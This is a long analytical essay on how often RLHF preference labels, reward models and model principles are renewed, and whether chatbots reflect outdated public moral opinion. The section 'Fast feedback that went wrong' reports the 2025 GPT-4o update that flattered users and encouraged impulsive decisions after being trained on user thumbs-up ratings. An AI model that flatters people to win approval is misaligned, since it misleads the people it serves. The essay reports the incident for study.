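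Response stability doesn't depend on the order of the answers. Someone who chose A five times and then B five times scores 0.5, the same as someone who alternated between them, although the first sequence looks like a change of mind and the second like indecision. Kiley and Vaisey's φ does depend on order, so applying their method to the repeated pairs would be a natural next step.

### Model stability and three patterns of change

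Keswani and his co-authors also looked for changes in the way people made decisions. They fitted a statistical model to each person's 60 choices from each session, estimating how much weight the person gave to each feature. They then had the models from two sessions predict the same 10,000 random pairs and measured how often the predictions agreed, after allowing for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

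If two sessions' models agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.7. Stability tended to be lower for sessions further apart, but the relationship was weak (a rank correlation of −0.12).

The researchers split participants at the median on each measure, which produced four groups and, by their reading, three patterns of change.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Decision model | People | Pattern over the sessions |
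|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | The same, starting from a more complex model |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept weighing many features in much the same way |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Changed the weights of the features considerably |

The labels are relative, because splitting at the median puts about half of the participants in the "unstable" category however steady the group is as a whole.

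The evidence for the last pattern is weaker than it looks. The researchers report that the total shift in feature weights rose strongly across sessions in this group, but the measure adds up the changes between successive sessions, so it can only rise. The more relevant finding is that the total was high in this group. Even that may reflect noisy estimates rather than changing preferences, because 60 choices are few for estimating eight weights. Someone who has a fixed rule but often wavers would produce a somewhat different model in each session. Such wavering would also help explain the correlation of 0.65 between the two stability measures.

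### Prediction errors

Keswani and his co-authors then trained AI models to predict participants' choices. One type learned from a single person's choices, using the Bradley–Terry method that reward models use. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. They also trained one GPT-2 language model on half of everyone's choices, and its gap was five points.

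The GPT-2 model is closer to an ordinary reward model, which learns from many annotators at once. It made more errors than the individual models in all four groups. The difference was smaller for this model because it predicted nobody especially well and so had less accuracy to lose on unstable people.

Some of the higher error was unavoidable. If a person doesn't give their usual answer a fifth of the time, a model that always predicts the usual answer will be wrong a fifth of the time, however recent its training data. So a high error rate alone doesn't show that a model is out of date.

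Rising errors are better evidence of change, because the error rate would stay flat if people were only wavering at a steady rate. The researchers trained a model on each session and tested it on later choices. In the least stable group, errors rose significantly over time for models trained on the first, third and fourth sessions, and the rise was nearly significant for the second. The estimated rise was about four points or less, so over these few days a person's general inconsistency mattered more than the age of the data.

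### Why the choices could not show the reason

The people who came to rely on fewer features may have been tired, since judging dozens of patients is hard work and concentrating on one feature saves effort. If so, their early choices are the better guide to what they believe, and a developer should disregard the change. But people also often work out what they value by making decisions, which would produce the same sequence of choices. In that case the later choices are the better guide, because they reflect an opinion that has had time to form.

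It is equally unclear why some people kept weighing many features. They may not have formed an opinion yet, or they may think each decision about a kidney deserves a fresh look.

Keswani and his co-authors note that methods exist for both kinds of change. A developer can give recent choices more weight if people have changed their minds, or use training methods that tolerate noisy labels if the changes are noise. Choosing the wrong method does harm, because extra weight on recent choices would teach the model the effects of fatigue, and treating every change as noise would discard real changes of mind. The researchers conclude that developers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices.

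Participants who completed all five sessions also rated how much each feature had influenced them. In the groups with stable answers, people's ratings matched their choices less well than in the other groups, apparently because they said that many features mattered but relied on only a few. The difference between groups was only borderline significant, but it suggests that an annotator's explanation may not accurately describe how they chose.

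The participants were members of the public deciding about invented patients, and doctors or people facing a real case might be more consistent. The sessions also ended within days, and nobody was interviewed a month or a year later, so it is unclear whether any change in a person's choices between the first session and the fifth lasted.

The GSS panels have the opposite problem, because their interviews are two years apart and can miss short-lived changes. Most of the 2020 rise in support for Black Lives Matter faded over weeks or months. People whose support rose might have given consistent answers throughout eight days in June, but many would have returned to their earlier views by their next GSS interview.

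## How often preference data and reward models are renewed

Whether a reward model reflects a swing like the one in June 2020 depends on when its developer last collected preference labels. Developers rarely publish those dates, and the dates they do publish are easy to misread because they update different parts of their systems on different schedules.

A developer collects preference labels by paying people, or prompting another AI model, to choose between answers. It can retrain a reward model on the same labels as often as it likes. It can also revise the written principles that annotators or AI judges follow, release new models and retire old ones. Because these updates can happen at different times, a chatbot released this month may have learned from a reward model trained last spring on labels from the year before, collected under even older instructions.

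### InstructGPT: about 40 people and no stated interval

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. It states that collecting comparisons of model answers and retraining on them "can be iterated continuously", but gives no interval. Most of the comparisons covered answers from models that had not yet been trained against a reward model.

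About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of roughly 33,000 prompts. Of the prompts, 1.1% asked for a moral judgment, or about 365 if that share held for the whole set. Another 7.7% asked for opinionated content. So a shift in public morality would directly affect only a small part of the labels.

OpenAI's instructions to contractors changed more than the moral questions did. OpenAI rewrote the instructions during the project as researchers worked out what they wanted to measure. It stopped asking whether an answer was "potentially harmful" because contractors had to guess how people would use the answer. Contractors put helpfulness first when they labeled training data, but OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A contractor could therefore rank the same two answers in opposite orders a few months apart without changing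 their views.

OpenAI also tested how much the choice of annotators mattered. It split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested the models on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for the groups in the training data and 69.6% for the unseen group. The drop is small, but 99% of the prompts were non-moral, so these averages can't show how well the models predicted the unseen group's moral choices.

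### Anthropic: weekly labels, but none about harm

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the fastest documented schedule. Anthropic updated an early assistant and its reward model roughly once a week for about five weeks, each time with fresh comparisons.

They did this because, as the assistant improved, crowdworkers were choosing between two good answers, and the reward model had seen few such pairs. The final reward model predicted 74% of choices between answers from the earliest assistant but only 67% between answers from the weekly versions. In a controlled test with datasets of equal size, crowdworkers preferred the assistant trained on a mixture of old and new comparisons to one trained only on the oldest.

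| Stage of collection | Helpfulness comparisons | Harm comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Initial assistant | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Assistant filtered by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Weekly updates, about five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

For the harm comparisons, crowdworkers tried to provoke the assistant into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful of two answers. Anthropic mostly let them decide what counted as harmful, so these labels come closest to recording ordinary people's moral opinions. None of them came from the weekly stage, so Anthropic did not renew the part of the data most exposed to changes in moral opinion.

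Even the helpfulness labels were only partly new, since Anthropic mixed each week's comparisons with all the earlier ones. The weekly batches made up 19% of the total. If the older labels on some question had split 70–30 and the new ones 60–40, the pooled split would be 68–32, so a ten-point change in opinion would appear as a change of about two points. The best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores would fall from 0.85 to 0.76, whereas the new labels alone would put it at 0.41.

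There were also few crowdworkers, and at one stage about 20 of them had produced some 80% of the data. The split among 20 people drawn at random from an evenly divided public can be 22 points off, however many labels each person provides. Anthropic noted that its pool of workers changed during the project, which could shift the labels far more than five weeks of change in public opinion would.

### Meta: new batches for each new version

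Meta followed a similar schedule for its open-weight model Llama 2. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators delivered comparisons in weekly batches, and Meta trained five successive versions of the chatbot as the batches arrived. Lambert counts 14 stages of collection, which would take a little over three months if they ran without a break.

Meta gave the same reason as Anthropic for collecting new comparisons. A reward model's accuracy can drop quickly when the chatbot starts writing answers unlike those the reward model learned from, so each new version of the chatbot needed comparisons of its own answers. The model that people rated changed from batch to batch.

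Meta's annotators had less freedom on moral matters than Anthropic's. Meta labelled each answer safe or unsafe and discarded every comparison in which an annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. When a pair contained one of each, the reward model was therefore always trained to prefer the safe answer.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta tuned Llama 3 in six rounds, collecting new preference labels in each. Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data available at the time, including labels from earlier rounds. For direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the chatbot directly from the labels without a separate reward model, it used only the latest batches.

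In his newsletter, Interconnects, Lambert guessed in 2024 that Meta had spent at least $10 million to $20 million on preference data. He attributed the number of rounds mostly to practical reasons, since vendors deliver data in rounds and small training runs reduce the risk of a bad final model. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Meta timed a round to follow a change in public opinion.

### HelpSteer: what changes when a new round comes out

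NVIDIA has published several rounds of preference data in its HelpSteer series. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) dates the first set to November 2023, HelpSteer2-Preference to October 2024 and its own set to March 2025, so the gaps were 11 months and five months. The labels and prompts are older than the release dates suggest. NVIDIA began annotating the newest set in August 2024, and the prompts came from people's chats with earlier models, some of them before April 2023.

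Between the last two rounds NVIDIA changed a great deal:

- It collected 40,476 comparisons, up from 9,125, and added science, programming and 13 languages other than English.
- It gathered answers from 17 models that were popular when annotation began.
- It used over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, from two vendors.

Coverage of moral questions did not grow with the rest of the data. NVIDIA removed prompts and answers containing harmful or illegal content, bias or stereotypes. It also removed comparisons on which annotators disagreed widely, reasoning that the task might be too subjective. Removing those comparisons is sensible for judging computer code, but it excludes the kind of question on which the public is divided and opinion might change.

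The second round also introduced a rule that can shift labels even when public opinion stays the same. Three to five people judge each comparison, and NVIDIA keeps the three judgments that agree most. If five annotators with equally strong preferences split three to two for answer A, NVIDIA drops the two judgments for B, so the final label follows the majority. When 60% of the public prefers A, a majority of five favours A 68% of the time, and the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores rises from 0.41 to 0.77. Opinion moving at 1.5 points a year would take about five and a half years to go from 60% to 68%.

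Preference ratings may also differ by vendor. Annotators from Scale AI tended to state strong preferences, while those from Translated, who handled the multilingual comparisons, more often chose "slightly better". Wang and her co-authors suggest that the vendors may train people differently, but the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

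### Old labels in new models

Developers who can't afford their own labels use public ones, and public datasets stay in use for years. For Llama 2, Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons and combined them with another 1.5 million from public sources. The oldest public set, which OpenAI published in 2020, compared summaries and contains little moral content. But Meta also trained its safety reward model on Anthropic's harm comparisons from 2022, so the judgments of Anthropic's crowdworkers helped train Meta's chatbot a year later.

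Anthropic's HH-RLHF appears to be the oldest general-purpose preference set still in common use. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) lists it among the main sources of human preference data, alongside an OpenAI set from 2021. Wang and colleagues consider its quality low by 2025 standards, though they note that newer sets have borrowed its prompts. Some later sets, such as Skywork-Preference (October 2024), combine earlier ones, so a recently released set can contain older labels.

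Reusing preference data doesn't always work. Meta saw no harm from including the public preference datasets and kept them partly for variety. But Lambert recalls that his team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, tried and failed to transfer one model's preference data to another on a small contract. Both accounts concern the quality of the resulting chatbot, and neither developer checked whether the moral opinions in the data were out of date.

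The table pairs each of five public datasets with the Gallup poll on same-sex relations nearest its release date. It shows how far each dataset's labels would now be from the American public's answers if they had matched those answers on release.

| Public set | Released | Morally acceptable, nearest Gallup poll | Distance from May 2026 (62%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | April 2022 | 71% | 9 points |
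| Open Assistant | April 2023 | 64% | 2 points |
| HelpSteer | November 2023 | 64% | 2 points |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | October 2024 | 64% | 2 points |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | March 2025 | 64% | 2 points |

The oldest set is the furthest from current public attitudes. It is now too accepting, whereas it would have been too disapproving if the 2001–2022 trend had continued. None of the sets really matched the public. Most HH-RLHF annotators were American, but many HelpSteer3 annotators were not.

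Some projects collect preference data continuously. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots, began gathering votes in April 2023 and had about 240,000 by January 2024, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2024). It was receiving 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day, with spikes when a new model appeared. The site uses the votes to rank chatbots, so a steady supply of votes does not necessarily mean that anyone is continuously retraining a reward model.

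### Less disclosure since 2023

Most of this detail comes from 2022 to 2024. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) used ten questions to assess the published documents of six model families, such as how developers chose annotators and how much preference data they collected, and graded each answer from 0 to 4. Only the early documents for OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama contained high-quality information, and later ones contained much less or none. OpenAI mentioned that it collected additional comparisons for GPT-4 but didn't give their number or date.

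Chalkidis found that the most recent documents, for GPT-5 and Claude 4, do not explain whether or how the companies use human labels. Some companies almost certainly still use them. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 mention workers who select preferred answers, and Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialist annotators in 2025. According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI labels in the newest models is unknown. Nobody outside the companies can calculate a refresh interval from these sources.

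Lambert describes how developers now also reward models for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a maths problem. These rewards don't depend on people's opinions, so they don't go out of date when moral attitudes change.

### When principles replace labels

Anthropic changed the source of its harm labels soon after the weekly experiment. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes a method in which people still judged which answers were more helpful, but an AI model judged harmlessness using a list of written principles. If a developer has an AI model relabel a whole dataset, every label will be new, but the moral views they reflect will be as old as the principles and the judging model.

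Anthropic based part of Claude's constitution, its list of principles, on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948. Anthropic published the constitution in May 2023. According to Chalkidis, the company had added a principle encouraging respect for disability rights by the time of Claude 3, in March 2024. In January 2026, 32 months after first publishing the list, Anthropic replaced it with a much longer document that explains the reasoning behind the values.

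OpenAI revises its equivalent, the Model Spec, more often. It published the first version in May 2024 and revised it in February, April, September, October and December 2025, about once every four months. The October and December revisions added guidance on users' mental health and on users under 18. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) announced a reorganisation of the whole document in October 2026. These changes respond to products, incidents and the company's own thinking, and a polling result would change the text only if someone at OpenAI decided it should.

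Users see no difference from a revised document until the developer trains a model on the new text or adds it to the instructions the model receives. Releases limit how soon that can happen. According to Chalkidis's dates, Anthropic released six versions of Claude between March 2023 and May 2025, about five months apart on average. Old models also stay in service. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026.

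### Fast feedback that went wrong

GPT-4o is also the best-documented case of a developer adding a fast source of feedback and regretting it. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made the chatbot flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. A week later, OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. A thumbs-down often identifies a bad answer, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that the new signal, together with changes to memory and training data, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The assessment did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

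OpenAI's tests before release had not detected the problem. The new version scored well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process and launched the update. It changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

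The feedback was recent and came from real users, so the problem was what it measured. Users clicked based on how they felt about an answer at that moment, with no guidelines and no second answer to compare it with. If people click on moral topics in the same way, a developer who updates from clicks every week will capture moods along with opinions. OpenAI fixed the problem by going back to an older model it had kept.

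### How far opinion moves in each interval

The table below multiplies each interval by 1.5 points a year, the pace at which acceptance of same-sex relations rose in Gallup's polls from 2001 to 2022. Most moral opinions move more slowly. Even at 1.5 points a year, a week's change amounts to about three people in 10,000, so steady changes in opinion can't justify collecting labels weekly, and Anthropic and Meta didn't try to justify it that way.

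Pooled preference labels can lag behind a sudden swing in opinion. Support for Black Lives Matter fell from 67% to 55% in Pew's polls between early June and mid-September 2020, enough time for about 14 weekly batches of labels. If support fell in a straight line and each batch was the same size, the pooled labels would have averaged 61% support, six points above the 55% Pew found a year later.

| Interval | Documented example | Movement at 1.5 points a year |
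|---|---|---|
| 1 week | Anthropic's updates in 2022; one batch for Llama 2 | 0.03 points |
| 5 weeks | Anthropic's whole weekly stage | 0.14 points |
| 14 weeks | All the batches for Llama 2 | 0.4 points |
| 4 months | Average gap between Model Spec versions, 2024–2025 | 0.5 points |
| 5 months | Average gap between Claude releases, 2023–2025 | 0.6 points |
| 11 months | HelpSteer to HelpSteer2-Preference | 1.4 points |
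| 1 year | – | 1.5 points |
| 21 months | GPT-4o's time in ChatGPT | 2.6 points |
| 32 months | Claude's constitution, first publication to replacement | 4 points |
| 4 years | – | 6 points |
| 4 years 8 months | Age of HH-RLHF in December 2026 | 7 points |

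## Language models tested against dated surveys

If a reward model passes on the opinions of the year its labels come from, a chatbot trained with it might reflect that year's public opinion more than today's. Companies rarely release their reward models, so researchers have looked for this effect in finished chatbots. In three studies, they asked chatbots to predict answers to the World Values Survey, then checked which year's results the predictions matched best.

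### Predictions with and without a year

Daryani and colleagues, who traced 40 countries' paths on a map of values, also tested Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.6-Plus, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They used ten survey indicators, including the importance of God and whether abortion and homosexuality are justifiable. In each prompt, the researchers described a population, gave a survey question and asked for the probability that a member of that population would choose each answer, not for the model's own view.

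The most detailed prompt began "Consider adults living in Argentina in 2017", with the country and year varying. Another version left out the year, and the least detailed mentioned only "a population of adults". The researchers asked each question ten times, averaged the predictions and placed them on the map using the same calculation as for real respondents.

Naming the country reduced the distance between predictions and the country's latest surveyed position from between 0.49 and 0.62 units to between 0.15 (Gemini) and 0.24 (Qwen). For comparison, the average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map. Average error varied more between countries than between models, ranging from 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand. Adding the year of the latest survey changed the average error by less than 0.01 for every model.

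### A lag of 4.5 to 7 years

To date the predictions made without a year, the researchers found each country's nearest past survey on the map. They left out the four countries that had barely moved. For all four models, the average distance was smallest for the latest survey and grew with the survey's age. In individual countries, though, the nearest survey was often an older one.

| Prediction | Average lag in years | Median lag in years | Average lag in surveys | Countries where the latest survey was nearest |
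|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.5 | 0 | 0.67 | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.7 | 0 | 0.69 | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.89 | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 0.97 | 36% |
| A survey picked at random | – | – | 1.19 | 30% |

The last row is a rough check on the others. Of the 36 countries, 22 had three surveys and 14 had four, so picking one at random for each country would give the latest survey 30% of the time. Claude did only slightly better, and its average lag, measured in surveys, is statistically indistinguishable from the random figure. Claude places countries fairly accurately, but its predictions contain little information about the date.

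Part of the lag comes from how it is calculated. A prediction can be nearest to an old survey but never to a future one, so the lag can't be negative, and prediction errors can only increase it. These errors are large compared with the changes in opinion. A country just above the researchers' threshold for stability moves 0.13 units in a decade, which is less than any model's average error. Gemini and Qwen had no lag in the typical country, and a minority of countries accounts for their averages of more than four years.

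### Too little movement and few reversals

The prompts that named a year produced a predicted path for each country. For the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, Claude predicted 45% of the real movement in the median case, Gemini 56%, GPT-5.5 58% and Qwen 68%. For the four stable countries, the models overestimated movement, with a median prediction of 0.11 to 0.17 units compared with a real median of 0.10.

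Both errors could arise if a model applied a similar drift towards secular and tolerant values to every country. Daryani and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the predicted changes between periods. For example, they compared the change predicted for 2005 to 2012 with what happened from 2012 to 2017. If a model's predictions reflect when a country changed, shuffling should make the match worse. It did for Gemini in every version of the test, for Claude and GPT-5.5 in some versions, and for Qwen in none.

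The models had even more trouble with reversals. Attitudes in six countries had reversed direction, which gives 24 cases across the four models. In seven cases, the predicted path turned sharply at the right survey. In four of those, it also covered at least half the real distance around the turn: Claude and GPT-5.5 for Japan, GPT-5.5 for Indonesia, and Gemini for Jordan. Claude's prediction for Zimbabwe turned back at the right time but covered only 19% of the distance. The half-distance rule is strict, since two other cases reached 48% and 44%, but a 40% threshold would still leave 18 of the 24 reversals missed.

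The study can't show whether the models would miss the recent fall in American acceptance of same-sex relations, because its latest US survey is from 2017.

### Two years, one prediction

Saha and colleagues tested six models on single questions instead of map positions: GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Qwen. For each of 10,360 pairs of an early and a late survey, they asked each model to predict the distribution of answers in each year. They also asked each question once without a year, and used those predictions to drop the quarter of question–country combinations that each model had the least information about.

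The two predictions in a pair were usually too similar. Where opinion had shifted by more than 0.03 on the researchers' measure, both predictions were closer to the same year's survey in 80% to 87% of pairs, depending on the model, and each was closer to its own year's survey in only 9% to 15%. For example, Canadian attitudes to abortion changed markedly between 1999 and 2022, but Llama's predictions for the two years were similar.

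Both predictions matched the older survey in 38% to 42% of shifted pairs and the newer one in 41% to 45%, whereas models that were simply out of date would usually match the older one. Without a year in the prompt, the newest survey was the closest match in 46% to 48% of cases. For Llama, the newest survey was closest 55% of the time where a question had two surveys, compared with 50% if a year were picked at random. Where a question had three or more, the figures were 36% and 31%. Llama's predictions lean slightly towards recent opinion, but they fit a fixed picture of each country better than a picture from any particular year.

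Naming the year improved between 20% and 44% of predictions and worsened a similar share. It helped consistently only for the older year in pairs where opinion had changed a great deal, cutting the error there by about 0.03. For the roughly three-quarters of pairs with little or moderate change, using the undated prediction for both years was more accurate than using the dated ones.

When opinion had shifted most, the models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, but the median change was only 26% to 40% as large as the change in opinion, even after leaving out pairs where the two predictions were identical. For these strong shifts, the models got the direction right in 94% of cases on family questions but in only about half on democracy and social inequality.

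### Why recent annotators are an uncertain explanation

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with three survey waves from 2005 to 2022, using 75 questions that appeared in all three. They found that both models came closest to the latest wave. This agrees with the averages that Daryani and colleagues found, but the test favoured the latest wave. The models matched most countries poorly, so the researchers kept only the countries that the models matched well in that wave.

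Liu and colleagues offered two explanations but tested neither. The first is that most of the human feedback used in training comes from present-day annotators, whose views resemble recent public opinion. The second is that social media and the mobile internet have made recent text more plentiful than older text.

Old labels probably did not cause the lag in the newer study. Most countries' latest surveys in that study are from 2017 to 2020, so a lag of 4.5 to 7 years corresponds to opinion between about 2010 and 2016. The publicly available preference datasets that developers reuse go back only to about 2020. Labels this recent would pull predictions towards the latest survey or past it. They could still produce an apparent lag if the annotators were more traditional than the public whose answers the model was predicting.

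Training text is a more plausible cause, because a base model learns from writing from many periods. An article from 2012 about a country's values stays online after opinion there has changed. The models may also have read summaries of older surveys, which researchers have had longer to write about.

The lag could also come from the survey dates. A model that is up to date in 2026 should differ from a survey taken in 2018, but the calculation counts any difference as an error. This matters most after a trend in attitudes reverses. In Gallup's polls, acceptance of same-sex relations peaked in 2022 and was back near its 2015 level by 2026. If the series had stopped in 2022, a model that matched the 2026 public would appear to reflect attitudes from about 2015.

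None of the three studies separates these causes, because each tested only finished models, whose text and labels had already had their effect.

### Predicting opinion and favouring answers

These tests also have a broader limitation as evidence about reward models, because a chatbot that estimates how Argentines would answer a survey is making a factual prediction. An annotator comparing two such estimates should choose the more accurate one, regardless of their own views on homosexuality.

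Predicting survey results is different from answering the woman who asked about her brother's wedding. A chatbot could correctly predict that 62% of Americans accept same-sex relations and still write the answer that first weighs whether the marriage is right, because its reward model scores that answer higher. A chatbot could also make a badly dated prediction even though its reward model reflects current opinion.

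Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, came closer to measuring what models favour. They asked versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3 saved at many points during training 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. This showed which stage of training had changed a model's stance.

Most of the change came before the models were trained on any preference labels, during supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model to imitate example answers. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on one dataset of chatbot conversations raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 points, while another dataset made answers more supportive.

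Preference training on two common datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, then changed the models' stances much less. With UltraFeedback, support for abortion rose by 5 to 11 points, depending on the training method. The researchers call the changes minimal, although support for action on climate change rose by up to 27 points. They found that the two answers in a typical pair take similar stances and differ mainly in style, so a preference label seldom records a moral opinion.

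To test whether clearer labels would have more effect, the researchers generated pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. Direct preference optimisation on these pairs strengthened a stance the chatbot already leaned towards or moved it partway towards the opposite stance, depending on which answers were preferred. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which unlike the first method uses a separate reward model, barely changed the stance on immigration because it penalises the chatbot for departing from its starting point. Stances moved more when the researchers weakened that penalty.

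Even if a reward model's labels were years out of date, a chatbot trained with PPO might show little sign of it. Researchers would need to examine the reward model directly to find out whether its labels reflect the attitudes of a particular period.

### An experiment with dated labels

The missing experiment would use one base model to train several reward models that differ only in the year their labels were collected. Each time, the vendor would recruit the same mix of annotators, who would judge the same pairs of answers under the same instructions. The two answers in each pair would need to take contrasting moral stances, as in the last experiment by Bhatia and colleagues.

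Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma model, using identical labels and settings so that only the base model differed. They then had each reward model score every token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary as a reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

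The Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while the Gemma-based models did so for words about relationships, such as "love". The gap was widest at the start of training, and it took about 100,000 labels to remove most of it. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both at that point. A reward model's scores therefore partly reflect the text its base model was trained on, even when its labels are recent.

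Using one base model would keep its influence the same for every set of labels. With only a few thousand labels, however, preferences inherited from the base model might hide a difference between years. The answer pairs also have to stay the same, because the chatbot that wrote them can affect the scores. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, and that the source of the preference data has a separate effect.

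*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) describes a way to compare a reward model's opinions with those of survey respondents. Researchers use the model to score each possible answer to a survey question, turn the scores into a distribution of opinion and compare it with the respondents' answers. Suppose the answers are "morally acceptable" and "morally wrong", and the model's training labels exactly matched Gallup's polls on same-sex relations. A model trained on labels from 2022 would score "acceptable" 0.90 higher than "wrong", and one trained on labels from 2026 would score it 0.49 higher.

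Researchers could then train the same chatbot with each reward model and repeat the survey predictions. Including base models with different training cut-off dates would help separate the three possible causes of the lag.

| Cause of the lag | Newer labels, same base model | Newer training text, same labels |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | Lag shrinks | No change |
| Training text | No change | Lag shrinks |
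| Survey dates | No change | No change |

An easier first step would be to give the survey prompts to an open-weight model before and after its preference training. If the lag is present before that training, the preference labels did not cause it.

The full experiment would need labels from 2018, which nobody can now collect. Existing public datasets can't replace them because they differ in prompts, answers and annotators as well as dates. Researchers could simulate old labels by setting the split of labels on each pair to match an old poll. This would show whether a difference of a few points remains after training, but not whether real annotators' choices follow the polls.

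Surveying real annotators repeatedly, starting now, would take years and many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 71% to 62% on a single question, each round would need about 430 annotators. With 40, about as many as OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the chance would be roughly one in seven.

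## How long it takes to tell a lasting change from a swing

A poll of a thousand people is far more likely than a round of 40 annotators to detect a nine-point fall, but polls of that size can still miss a slow trend for years. Waiting longer between readings gives a slow trend time to exceed the sampling error and a short-lived swing time to fade.

### Two readings of a steady trend

Suppose support for a view rises by 1.5 points a year, as acceptance of same-sex relations did in Gallup's polls from 2001 to 2022, and each poll has a margin of error of 4 points. The margin is 1.96 times the standard error, the typical size of the chance error, so the standard error is 4/1.96, or 2.04 points. About two polls in three land within that distance of the true figure.

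Two such polls must differ by 5.7 points before chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. If opinion moves 1.5 points a year, a change that large takes 3.8 years.

Even then, the pollster has only a 50% chance of detecting the trend. Opinion has moved by exactly the required 5.7 points, and sampling error is as likely to shrink the measured difference as to enlarge it. A better chance takes longer:

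wait in years = (1.96 + z) × 2.04 × √2 ÷ 1.5

The √2 appears because both polls contain error. The wait is 3.8 years for a 50% chance of detecting the trend (z = 0), 5.4 years for an 80% chance (z = 0.84) and 6.2 years for a 90% chance (z = 1.28). The average attitude question in Rosenfeld's comparison moved by only 0.34 points a year. At that speed, it takes 24 years to have an 80% chance of detecting the trend.

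### Fitting a line through several readings

A pollster who has readings from the years in between can use them all by finding the straight line that fits them best. The slope of the line estimates the change per year:

slope = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ Σ(t − t̄)²

In the formula, t is the year of a reading, y is its result, a bar means the average, and Σ means the sum over all readings. Gallup found 71%, 71%, 69%, 68% and 65% support for same-sex marriage in its polls from 2022 to 2026. The average is 68.8%, and the middle year is 2024. The 2022 reading is two years before the middle and 2.2 points above the average, so it adds −2 × 2.2, or −4.4, to the numerator. The five readings together give a numerator of −15. The denominator is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4, or 10, so the slope is −1.5 points a year.

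The slope has its own standard error:

standard error of the slope = 2.04 ÷ √Σ(t − t̄)²

For five yearly readings, the standard error of the slope is 2.04/√10, or 0.65, which gives a margin of about 1.3 points a year. The true fall in support for same-sex marriage is therefore probably between 0.2 and 2.8 points a year. This range barely excludes zero, and it slightly overstates the evidence for a real fall, because a series that starts at a record high tends to slope downwards.

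With four yearly readings, the margin of error on the slope is 1.8 points a year, too wide to detect a trend of 1.5 points a year. Five readings are enough, and they take four years to collect. The three middle readings add little, because the first and last account for 8 of the 10 units in the denominator of the margin formula. Monthly polls of the same size shorten the wait to about two years.

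| Readings | Shortest wait that can detect the trend | Chance of detecting it by then | Wait for at least an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 3.8 years | 50% | 5.4 years |
| Yearly, with a fitted line | 4 years (5 readings) | 64% | 5 years (6 readings) |
| Monthly, with a fitted line | 1.9 years (24 readings) | 55% | 2.4 years (30 readings) |

Halving the wait is expensive. With about 1,000 people in each poll, six yearly polls require 6,000 interviews and 30 monthly polls require 30,000.

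The table assumes that sampling error is the only noise. Atmospheric scientists have a similar problem with measurements of ozone and ultraviolet light, which wander for natural reasons. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, give a formula for how many years of monthly data provide a 90% chance of detecting a trend:

years = [3.3 × (s ÷ b) × √((1 + c) ÷ (1 − c))]^(2/3)

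In this formula, s is the standard deviation of the monthly noise, b is the trend per year, and c is the correlation between one month's noise and the next. With s at 2.04 and b at 1.5, the wait is 2.7 years if c is 0 and 3.9 years if c is 0.5. Sampling errors in separate polls are unrelated, so they give a c of 0. Real swings in opinion carry over from month to month, and a swing that loses half its size every month gives a c of 0.5. For a poll with both kinds of noise, the wait is between these two figures.

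### Where larger samples stop helping

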